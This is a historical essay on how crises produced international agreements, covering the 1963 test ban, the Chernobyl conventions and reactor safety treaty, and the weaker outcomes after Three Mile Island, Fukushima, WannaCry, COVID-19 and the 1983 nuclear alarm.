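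On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain put two complete draft treaties before the disarmament conference in Geneva, one banning all tests and requiring inspections, and the other banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The next day, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), the American delegate, Arthur Dean, said his government preferred the full ban but would sign either. He argued that the partial treaty would reduce fallout and discourage new nuclear powers, since no country had yet made its first test underground. It needed no international machinery, and he thought states could negotiate it quickly.

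Vasily Kuznetsov rejected the partial ban on behalf of the Soviet Union. He argued that outlawing three kinds of test would legalize the fourth, underground testing, which would intensify the arms race while giving the public a false impression of progress.

Eleven months later the Western negotiators took the same draft to Moscow. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* records that Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, insisted on presenting it to Khrushchev. Harriman and Fisher's *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* reports on the state of the talks by going through "six articles of August 27 draft". The table compares that draft with the treaty.

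| Subject | Western draft, August 1962 | Treaty, August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Where tests are banned | In the atmosphere, above it, and in territorial or high seas | In the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Underground tests | Allowed unless radioactive debris crosses the state's borders | The same, with a statement that the parties seek a total ban |
| Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes | Allowed under conditions | Banned wherever weapons tests are banned |
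| Withdrawal | On three listed grounds, after requesting a conference | If a state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, with three months' notice |
| Amendments | Two-thirds of the parties, including the original three | A majority of the parties, including the original three |
| International inspection | None | None |

Bechhoefer, a lawyer who had advised American disarmament delegations, finds the definition of prohibited explosions substantially the same in both texts. The rule on underground tests was the hardest part to draft. If the treaty had permitted them without conditions, a state could have buried a bomb under three feet of loose earth and spread as much radioactivity as an explosion in the open air. The drafters therefore made an underground test's legality depend on where its debris went, and Soviet negotiators accepted their wording.

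The treaty also forbids states to cause, encourage or take part in prohibited tests elsewhere. Dean had described almost the same duty in August 1962, as part of the draft for a full ban, although Bechhoefer dates it to the last month of negotiation. The Western text that Soviet negotiators received in July 1963 also included it.

The Soviet Union contributed mainly to the preamble, which gives general disarmament as the principal aim. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* records that the Americans tried to change the preamble's language, but the final text kept the Soviet reference to ending the production and testing of all weapons, "including nuclear weapons". Most of the binding rules came from the Western draft, which the Soviet Union had rejected the year before. The crisis therefore cannot explain what the treaty banned, although it may help to explain why states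 adopted it.

### From Kennedy's speech to the treaty in force

The crisis did not break the deadlock immediately. Talks on inspections failed again in early 1963, and Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted to bring spies into his country. By Bechhoefer's account, the negotiations still appeared deadlocked in June.

Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had meanwhile been corresponding in secret. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for reducing Cold War tension and announced that the three governments would hold high-level talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt. Four days later he again refused to accept inspectors. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he offered to sign a treaty banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The State Department's *Memorandum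 for the Record, August 21* (1963), an official's retrospective account, says that Washington considered the partial ban much more seriously after this offer.

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British representative, faced the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances as well as a test ban. Khrushchev did not insist on the pact. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko readily accepted several Western clauses but objected to an exception for peaceful explosions, which he thought would weaken the treaty, and to a clause on withdrawal, which he thought would make a bad impression on the public. Hailsham agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce while entering a marriage.

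The Americans could not give up the withdrawal clause, because they expected China to test a bomb and needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. To keep the clause, they dropped their proposal to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions from the ban. The compromise wording names no country and lets each state withdraw if it decides that events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The three delegations initialled the text on 25 July, ten days after talks began, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

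Kennedy still had to persuade his own military. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the United States could maintain its superiority only by testing "in all environments". Kennedy discussed their opposition on 9 July, in a recording released by the Kennedy Library (Acronym Institute, 2007). In August the Chiefs gave their support on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring of other countries. Kennedy also assured the Senate that the treaty would not "halt American nuclear progress". On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

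The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, just over two months after signature and less than a year after the crisis. This was possible because it required ratification only by the three original parties. If it had also required ratification by France or China, it might never have entered into force.

### Why the Soviet Union accepted in 1963

The West had offered a ban without inspectors for almost two years, so the main thing to explain is why Khrushchev changed his mind.

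The crisis probably mattered more through its effect on Kennedy and Khrushchev than through public panic. It gave both leaders a reason to keep writing to each other, and Burr and Montford credit their secret messages and Kennedy's speech with getting negotiations moving. Fear after the crisis is the most familiar explanation, and some evidence supports it. Burr and Montford conclude that the danger increased interest in a test ban on both sides, and Khrushchev renewed his offer of two or three inspections in late 1962. But fear should have had the most effect while it was fresh, and the United States began a new series of underground tests in February 1963, while Khrushchev dismissed a partial ban until late spring.

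Concern about fallout explains what the treaty banned better than when it was signed. The ban covered the explosions that most obviously spread radioactivity, and years of campaigning helped Kennedy win public approval for it. Bechhoefer judges that all states saw the reduction in fallout as the treaty's most important net gain. But the concern had been strong since the 1950s. When Kuznetsov turned down the partial ban in August 1962, the Soviet Union was testing bombs of tens of megatons in the atmosphere. Public pressure kept the proposal under discussion but had not been enough to make Moscow accept it.

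The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China best fits the timing of the test ban. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at almost the same time as Harriman was negotiating there. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate on an emotional issue. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China's nuclear programme, and his advisers even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against it.

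The evidence about Khrushchev's thinking is less direct. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes the American negotiator Harriman as only "beginning to piece together a logical theory" of his motives on 18 July. Khrushchev did not respond to American hints about joint action, and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. Soviet officials also worried that West Germany might gain access to nuclear weapons through an American plan for a shared NATO fleet. Concern about China is a persuasive explanation for the timing, but the evidence for it rests heavily on Harriman's inferences.

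Better detection is a weaker explanation for the treaty's timing. Kennedy and Macmillan had already judged in September 1961 that national instruments could monitor an atmospheric ban. Research had also allowed the Americans to ask for fewer inspections under a full ban, though Dean maintained that no instrument could yet identify every underground event. Detection technology therefore helps explain why the treaty did without inspectors and left out underground tests, but not why Moscow accepted in July 1963 what it had refused two years earlier.

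Both superpowers had just completed large series of tests and could continue testing underground, so the treaty placed few limits on their weapons designers. Most likely, the missile crisis made the leaders more willing to reach some agreement, the failure of the inspection talks left a partial ban as the only option, and the dispute with China made it attractive to Khrushchev in the summer of 1963. Without the crisis, the same draft might still have become a treaty, perhaps a few years later, but it is much harder to see why the hotline would have been set up when it was.

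### What the treaty left out

The treaty stopped atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it first. More than 100 others joined, but France and China refused because they regarded it as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50 in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s.

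Underground testing became routine for the superpowers, much as Kuznetsov had warned before his government changed its position. Some underground tests by both countries leaked radioactive gases and particles across international borders after 1963, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). American officials regarded some Soviet leaks as "technical violations", but an informal understanding spared both governments public criticism.

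The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more. Burr and Montford call the treaty both a significant public health success and a sign of the deeper failure to ban all tests.

Many countries without nuclear weapons had accepted the treaty hoping that more would follow quickly. In November 1963 the UN General Assembly voted by 104 to 1 to ask the Geneva negotiators to continue towards a complete ban "with a sense of urgency". The five established nuclear powers did not sign such a ban until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

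## Why did Chernobyl produce two conventions within five months?

As with the 1963 test ban, much of the text of the two conventions already existed. By January 1985, experts from both sides of the Cold War had agreed on when a country should warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident, and on what terms foreign teams should come to help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy, had published their conclusions as advice that no state had to follow. Chernobyl led governments to turn much of this advice into law. Governments also had published advice on how to build and run reactors safely, but they took eight years to agree on a treaty about that.

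### From the explosion to the signing

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. According to Berthold Moser's essay in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), so much radioactive material escaped because graphite in the reactor core burned and the building had no steel and concrete shield to hold in the gases. The gases carried material some 1,500 metres into the air.

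The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation, and Moscow acknowledged an accident only after Swedish officials pressed it. By then radioactive material had crossed several borders.

On 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided in special session to have government experts draft agreements on notification and assistance "on an urgent basis". The Board is a group of member states that oversees the agency between its annual conferences. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, opened the drafting meeting on 21 July. Experts from 62 countries had finished both drafts by mid-August, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, an article in the agency's own bulletin.

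The experts therefore finished before 25 August, when a meeting began in Vienna at which Soviet scientists gave their full account of the accident. The experts could write rules on warnings and help without knowing why the reactor had exploded, because everyone knew where the radiation had come from.

The agency's General Conference, in which all members sit, held a special session from 24 to 26 September and adopted both conventions on the last day. Each would enter into force 30 days after three states had consented to be bound, which they could do by signature alone. The Early Notification Convention took effect on 27 October, so three states must have consented almost immediately. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987. By August 1987, 68 states had signed or ratified the Early Notification Convention, including the Soviet Union, the United States and China.

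### Why the earlier rules were voluntary

Governments had been discussing nuclear accidents for nearly thirty years before Chernobyl. From 1959 the IAEA had a plan for sending help, and in 1963 it signed an assistance agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In the mid-1960s it worked on a draft assistance treaty for all its members, but concluded that they would not agree to one. In 1967 it instead circulated model agreements that states could adopt in pairs or small groups. From 1977 some neighbouring European countries signed agreements on warnings and mutual help.

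The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 revived the idea of a general treaty. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. But the Board's resolution of 24 February 1982 only asked experts to study "the most appropriate means" of responding to the need for mutual help. The need was fairly clear, since 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire that year indicated they might be unable to cope with a major radiation accident alone.

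The experts recommended a single set of terms that two states could adopt quickly in an emergency. A second group wrote these terms in five days in April 1983, and the IAEA published them as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984). In May 1984 another group, with members from 19 countries, dealt with warnings. Its work became *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985). The Soviet Union sent participants to this group less than two years before it failed to warn Sweden.

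According to Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall, three of the agency's lawyers, governments recognised the benefits of a binding agreement but expected negotiations to take a long time, so they started with these advisory texts, which might later serve as the basis for a treaty.

Governments also had political reasons to avoid binding rules. Norbert Pelzer, a German specialist in nuclear law, points out that they regarded nuclear power as an important source of energy and a proof of technical skill, and saw outside rules as interference. States had long accepted binding rules for ships and aircraft, which routinely cross borders, but a nuclear power station stays in one country. The Cold War made warnings even more sensitive, because reporting an accident revealed something about a country's nuclear industry.

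### How the guidelines became treaties

The tables below compare the guidelines with the treaties, using the texts in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. The first table covers warnings.

| Subject | Guidelines, January 1985 | Early Notification Convention, September 1986 |
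|---|---|---|
| What to report | An actual or potential release that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
| Whom to tell, and when | Neighbouring states, "forthwith" | The IAEA and every state that the release affects or may affect, "forthwith" |
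| What to tell them | The facility, the time and nature of the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, monitoring results and protective measures | The same, plus the known or assumed cause and the expected behaviour of the release |
| Contact points | On duty 24 hours a day | On duty continuously |
| Confidentiality | Recipients keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gives it in confidence |
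| Joint planning | Shared emergency plans, regular exercises and preparations for evacuation across borders | No requirement |

The definition of a reportable accident is almost the same in both texts. The 1986 drafters mainly changed "should" to "shall" and extended the duty to notify beyond neighbouring states. The extension mattered because Sweden, the first foreign country to raise the alarm, had no land border with the Soviet Union.

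They also left out useful material, including the guidelines' practical test for when to send a warning. If a plant's operator had alerted the local authorities, and the plant's emergency plan covered part of another country, officials should notify that country at once. The convention also omits nearly everything the guidelines recommended doing before an accident, apart from naming contact points, and merely invites states to consider further agreements among themselves.

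The second table covers assistance.

| Subject | Guidelines, January 1984 | Assistance Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to help | None | None, but a state must promptly say whether it can help |
| Control of the work | The requesting state has overall control, and the helpers name someone to run their own team | The same |
| Cost | The requesting state pays unless the two sides agree otherwise | Helpers may offer free assistance and must consider, among other things, the needs of developing countries |
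| Harm caused while helping | The requesting state deals with claims against the helpers | The same, except for wilful misconduct, but states may opt out |
| Legal protection for helpers | "Necessary" privileges and immunities | Immunity from arrest and prosecution for acts done in the course of helping, but states may opt out |
| Disputes | Arbitration at the request of any party if talks fail | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice if talks fail for a year, but states may opt out |

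The treaty again follows the guidelines closely, and its preamble acknowledges the agency's work on them. Moser reports that the treaty's technical annex describes three phases of assistance, lasting from hours to two days, from days to weeks, and from months to years. The annex to the 1984 guidelines describes the same three phases.

The opt-outs are the most revealing change. In 1984 the experts could recommend arbitration and protection from lawsuits without conditions, because no government would have to accept either. Once the same terms would be binding, governments wanted a way to refuse them. A voluntary text can therefore make governments seem closer to agreement than they are, even when its wording is ready to use in a treaty.

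### The agency, Blix and the Soviet leadership

Watanabe notes that the IAEA's statute does not expressly list preparing treaties among the agency's functions. But in 1986 the agency had most of what a quick negotiation required. The Soviet Union and the United States were both members, the Board could meet within weeks, the staff included lawyers as well as nuclear engineers, and the General Conference could adopt a finished text. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who should call a conference, and Moscow might have taken a Western invitation as an accusation.

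Blix, a Swedish lawyer and former foreign minister, had led the agency since 1981, so he was in charge when it produced both sets of guidelines. His opening speech on 21 July discussed the wording of a numbered article in the assistance agreement, which shows that the delegates had a draft on the first day. The draft referred to states "using best endeavours", and some delegates had asked whether this meant anything. Pelzer quotes Blix's reply that it was "a bona fide obligation – but it does not go very far". In the adopted treaty, the phrase describes the agency's efforts, and a state that receives a request only has to decide whether it can help and reply.

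The Soviet leadership's change of attitude was just as necessary. It first hid the accident, but Mikhail Gorbachev later called for "an international regime" for the safe development of nuclear energy. His appeal appears in an agency document dated 20 May, the day before the Board ordered the drafts. The Soviet government had lost credibility by keeping silent, so it had good reason to support a treaty on early warning, especially one that did not assign it fault or require it to pay for the damage. Other nuclear governments had their own motive. Rautenbach and his colleagues write that the nuclear community wanted to restore public confidence in nuclear power.

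Three governments asked the IAEA for a convention in 1982, but got only a study and two sets of guidelines, even though the agency already had its Board, its lawyers and members from both blocs. In 1986 the same Board ordered two treaties less than a month after the accident. The accident therefore best explains why states agreed to be bound, although it helped that the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted to appear more open. The agency and its guidelines explain how states could finish the treaties in five months.

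### What the conventions left out

The Early Notification Convention gives affected states a legal right to be warned, which Sweden did not have in April 1986. The state where the accident happens must notify them either directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the warning on at once. That state must then send further information as the emergency develops and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer affected states' questions. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to report the Chernobyl accident as soon as a release across its border was likely.

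But the state where an accident happens makes the first judgement about whether it is reportable. The treaty sets no radiation level above which an accident becomes significant for another country. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and no inspector checks whether a government that stayed silent had an accident to report. A release as large as Chernobyl's would be hard to dispute, and foreign instruments would detect it. The state's discretion matters more for a smaller accident, which other countries might never discover.

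The treaty covers only part of the military use of nuclear energy. It applies to listed facilities and activities, including "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and Moser concludes that it covers listed facilities whether they are civil or military. But the list omits nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, so reporting an accident with a bomb is voluntary. India complained about the omission of weapons and tests when it signed. Moser calls the gap regrettable but explains that nuclear-armed states were not prepared to accept international rules for their weapons.

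Enforcement is weak. Neither treaty penalizes a state that stays silent or refuses to help, and a state can withdraw on a year's notice. If a dispute lasts more than a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has declared that it does not accept those procedures. Several states did so when they signed.

The Assistance Convention is also unclear about what it covers. It applies to a nuclear accident or a "radiological emergency", but does not define the latter. Moser finds it unclear whether a country harmed by the use of nuclear weapons could invoke the treaty, and recommends an amendment to clarify this.

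The speed of the negotiations probably explains the missing definition, but it is a poor explanation for the opt-outs and the exclusion of weapons. Pelzer, answering lawyers who criticised the treaties, argues that the treaties "reflect what was achievable" while East and West were still in confrontation. The later treaty on reactor safety supports his argument, because its drafters had far more time and still gave no court power over disputes. A longer negotiation in 1986 might have produced clearer wording, but probably not stricter duties.

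Governments left compensation to separate, much slower negotiations. Two older treaties, adopted in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, made nuclear plant operators liable for accidents. In January 1989 the treaties covered about a third of the world's 414 power reactors and none of the Soviet Union's 56. States adopted a protocol linking the two treaties in September 1988, but wider reform of nuclear liability continued until 2004. Compensation rules had also taken longer than response rules after the Torrey Canyon spill.

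The IAEA has since supplied much of the practical planning that the drafters left out of the treaty. In 1989 it published a manual on how to send and verify warnings, which has gone through several editions. It also runs a 24-hour emergency centre and organises exercises, such as one in May 2005 that simulated a serious accident at the Cernavoda plant in Romania. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties to the Early Notification Convention, including four international organisations.

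### Why reactor safety took until 1994

A warning system only limits the harm after an accident. To prevent one, governments needed rules on how operators build, staff and run reactors. They could draw on the IAEA's nuclear safety standards programme, which began in 1974 and had prepared five codes and 55 more detailed guides for power plants by the time of Chernobyl.

People had suggested a binding safety treaty since the 1960s, but Pelzer knows of no serious attempt by a group of states to make the standards compulsory. Complying with such a treaty would have cost much more than complying with the 1986 conventions. A state could promise to report accidents without changing its reactors, whereas a strict safety treaty might require it to rebuild or close plants that supplied its electricity. In 1989 the Soviet Union was still running 17 or 18 reactors of the Chernobyl type.

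The agency revised its codes in 1988, but they remained voluntary. In 1990 the members of the European Community proposed a conference on nuclear safety, which met in Vienna in September 1991. There the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, called for a convention. The General Conference asked for an outline later that month, and in February 1992 the Board set up a drafting group, which grew to about 100 experts from 45 countries. The group met seven times over two years.

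Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, the group's secretary, describes two camps. Countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, wanted a treaty that also covered research reactors and radioactive waste, with detailed standards in annexes or protocols. Some wanted compulsory safety checks by the IAEA. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted a single text with broad principles, limited to power plants. The agency's staff had proposed a framework convention with protocols, but the countries with large programmes got most of what they wanted.

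The group based its work on another existing draft, a short IAEA statement of safety principles called *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*. That draft was written for national regulators, so lawyers and engineers had to work out which duties belonged to a plant's operator and which to its government. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994. It required 22 ratifications, including 17 from states that had started up at least one reactor, and entered into force on 24 October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion.

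Chernobyl's part in this treaty is harder to establish than its part in the earlier two. Pelzer mainly credits the accident, because it convinced politicians that they could not leave reactor safety entirely to each state. Jankowitsch-Prevor puts more weight on the European proposal of 1990, whose sponsors wanted the IAEA to contribute to the 1992 United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. The collapse of communist rule probably mattered as well, because it left Western governments worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors in countries that now wanted their help. Chernobyl had made these reactors notorious, but five years passed before anyone proposed the convention at the Vienna conference, so public alarm alone cannot explain its timing.

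### How far the 1994 convention binds

The convention creates legal duties, but most are general. Each party must have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator that is effectively separate from any body promoting nuclear energy. It must ensure that plants have enough money and trained staff throughout their lives, and that emergency plans exist and are tested regularly. Before building a new plant, it must consult nearby parties that the plant is likely to affect. The treaty applies only to civil power stations on land.

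States kept much of their freedom over existing plants. Governments had to review the plants' safety as soon as possible and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If they could not bring a plant up to standard, they had to plan to close it "as soon as practically possible", but they could consider their energy needs, the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic effects of closure. Jankowitsch-Prevor says the clause was clearly aimed at reactors in central Europe and the former Soviet Union.

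The treaty has no inspectors or penalties. Its negotiators called it an "incentive convention", meaning it relies on each state's own interest in safe reactors and on pressure from other governments. At least once every three years, each party must report on how it has carried out its duties and answer questions from the others at a review meeting. The discussions are confidential. Parties that disagree about what the treaty means consult each other at these meetings, and neither can take the other to court under the convention.

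Rautenbach and his colleagues say that the first three review meetings went better than some skeptics had expected, and that the 2005 meeting found every party present in compliance. That is weak evidence, because governments were judging one another in private and the account comes from people who worked for the agency that serves as the treaty's secretariat. Other signs are more persuasive. About three times as many delegates attended the second meeting as the first, and many states began to publish their reports and their answers to questions voluntarily. India, the last country with an operating nuclear power plant still outside the treaty, ratified it in March 2005. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* adds that states strengthened the review process after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

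## Why did other disasters and near misses lead to weak agreements or none?

Chernobyl is the only serious accident at a nuclear power station after which states adopted new treaties within months. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 changed rules within some countries and produced voluntary advice for the rest. WannaCry and COVID-19 did damage in far more countries than these accidents, but WannaCry led to no treaty and COVID-19 led to one that no state can yet sign. The nuclear alarms of 1983 and 1995 produced even less, though they might have ended in greater destruction than any of these events.

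### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to partly melt down, and mechanical failures and operators' mistakes made it worse. Very little radioactive material escaped and nobody died at the time, but The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, estimates that about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

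Most of the reforms that followed the Three Mile Island accident were American. A presidential commission under John Kemeny prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change operator training, emergency planning and control room design. In December 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and let members compare their performance, so badly run plants came under pressure from the rest of the industry.

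Foreign governments mostly collected information. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the State Department passed American reports to many other countries. In 1982 the IAEA began offering expert safety reviews of individual plants, but only to countries that requested them.

The Option Space argues that no treaty followed the Three Mile Island accident because it harmed no other country and exposed failings that the United States could correct alone. The first reason is persuasive. The second is only partly right, since the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention afterwards, which the IAEA's Board reduced to a study. Countries had no general duty to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident in 1979, and they still had none when Chernobyl happened in 1986. But after Three Mile Island, no foreign government could show that the lack of such a duty had hurt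 its people, so governments that preferred voluntary advice faced little pressure to explain why.

The accident still helped later. It led to the IAEA guidelines that became the 1986 conventions, and to the American institute that nuclear companies around the world copied after Chernobyl when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

### Fukushima

Fukushima did much more harm. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Only this accident and Chernobyl have reached the top level of the international scale for nuclear accidents. But most of the radioactive material fell on Japan or the Pacific Ocean, and Japan did not hide the accident from other countries.

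In September 2011 the IAEA's members adopted a voluntary Action Plan. Switzerland wanted a binding rule, and in 2013 it proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required new plants to be able to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated the surrounding area for a long time. It would also have applied these objectives to existing plants to identify improvements.

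The parties sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States, which had more reactors than any other country, opposed it. Refitting old plants could be very expensive. Three-quarters of the parties would also have to ratify an amendment, which might take years and leave countries bound by different versions of the treaty.

The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. It keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration has no legal force, although the parties agreed to discuss it at their review meetings. Delegates in 2015 had turned a proposed duty into a statement of principles. Drafters did the reverse in 1986, when they made a treaty out of guidelines by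 changing "should" to "shall".

The delegates could not agree on how much governments would have to spend on reactors they already had, the same question that had weakened the convention in 1994. Lack of preparation cannot explain this result, because they had a short, finished text, a treaty to insert it into and a permanent agency to help them. The European Union wrote a similar objective into law for its own members in July 2014, so a smaller group of countries was able to agree on one.

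### WannaCry

The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 crossed borders within hours. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency had built a tool to attack that flaw, and hackers had published the tool a month earlier. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. It slowed only because a British researcher studying the code registered a web address that turned out to act as an off switch.

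Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already proposed a treaty in February 2017. His "Digital Geneva Convention" would have barred governments from attacking civilian systems and required them to report software flaws instead of stockpiling them. But governments had not negotiated a text, and they increasingly disagreed. In June 2017 a group of government experts at the United Nations failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. In November 2018 France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration that the United States, Russia and China did not join at the time.

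The attack did lead to stronger national cyber authorities and somewhat clearer norms about what states should not do in cyberspace, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House study of crises (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026).

Attribution was one obstacle to anything more. The American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, seven months after the attack, and North Korea denied it. A treaty was unlikely to restrain North Korea. The governments best able to negotiate one also had a reason to resist it, because a rule against hoarding software flaws would have deprived their intelligence agencies of a useful tool. Meanwhile, anyone could fix the immediate problem by installing an update.

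### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 shows that the scale of a disaster does not determine the strength of the agreement that follows. Besides causing many deaths, the pandemic overwhelmed health systems and brought the world economy almost to a halt (UN Geneva, 2025). In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a new instrument on pandemics. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States did not take part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

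The delegates were able to finish in 2025 because they postponed the hardest part, the detailed rules for a system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating drug companies would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. The detailed rules belong in an annex, and states cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted that annex (WHO 2025, Article 31).

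| Step | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Adoption by the World Health Assembly | Adopted in May 2025 |
| Pathogen-sharing annex | Adoption by the Assembly | Missed the May 2026 deadline; new target is May 2027 |
| Signature | An adopted annex | Not yet open |
| Ratification | 60 states or regional organisations | None so far |
| Entry into force | 30 days after the sixtieth ratification | No date |

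The latest round of talks, held from 2 to 13 November 2026, ended without a finished annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that member states renewed their commitment to the May 2027 target. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex then, 60 governments must still complete their own procedures, so the agreement is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

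The dispute is over what countries that supply pathogens are guaranteed in return. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round raised the need for contracts, and that developing countries want these to bind drug manufacturers. The African countries have proposed that samples and data stay under the control of the country or region they come from, and that a manufacturer get access only after accepting its terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

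Some participants reply that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway, which would leave supplying countries much less to bargain with. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, answered that finding a sequence is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it. It also argued that countries will share quickly if they can see what they get in return. Governments with large drug industries have worried that strict conditions would slow research or discourage companies from joining.

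Delegates also show little sign of urgency. In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". A few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, has urged them to accept a workable system they can improve later.

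Governments could have let the main agreement take effect first and dealt with pathogen sharing in a later protocol. Countries that supply pathogens probably had good reason to refuse, because wealthier countries would have had less reason to give way on vaccines once they had the rest of the treaty. Making signature depend on the annex protected the suppliers' bargaining position but delayed provisions that hardly anyone opposed.

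If a pandemic emergency begins before the agreement enters into force, the resolution that adopted it only urges states to take measures in line with the agreement "on a voluntary basis", whereas provisional application would have created legal duties. Even once the agreement is in force, its duties will be fairly light. WHO will have no power to order lockdowns or vaccination, the body that oversees compliance must be "non-punitive", and a dispute can go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

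COVID-19 changed binding law more quickly through an existing treaty. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report serious outbreaks. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency" alert level and a committee to help put the rules into practice. Like changes to the convention on safety at sea, they bound every state that did not object in time. They took effect on 19 September 2025, although the United States rejected them. Chatham House's judgement that the pandemic produced little or nothing lasting is somewhat too harsh, because governments agreed on new rules for raising the alarm, though not on how to share scarce vaccines.

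### The nuclear alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

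Relations between the superpowers were already very bad, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983 and killed all 269 people on board. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-armed aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

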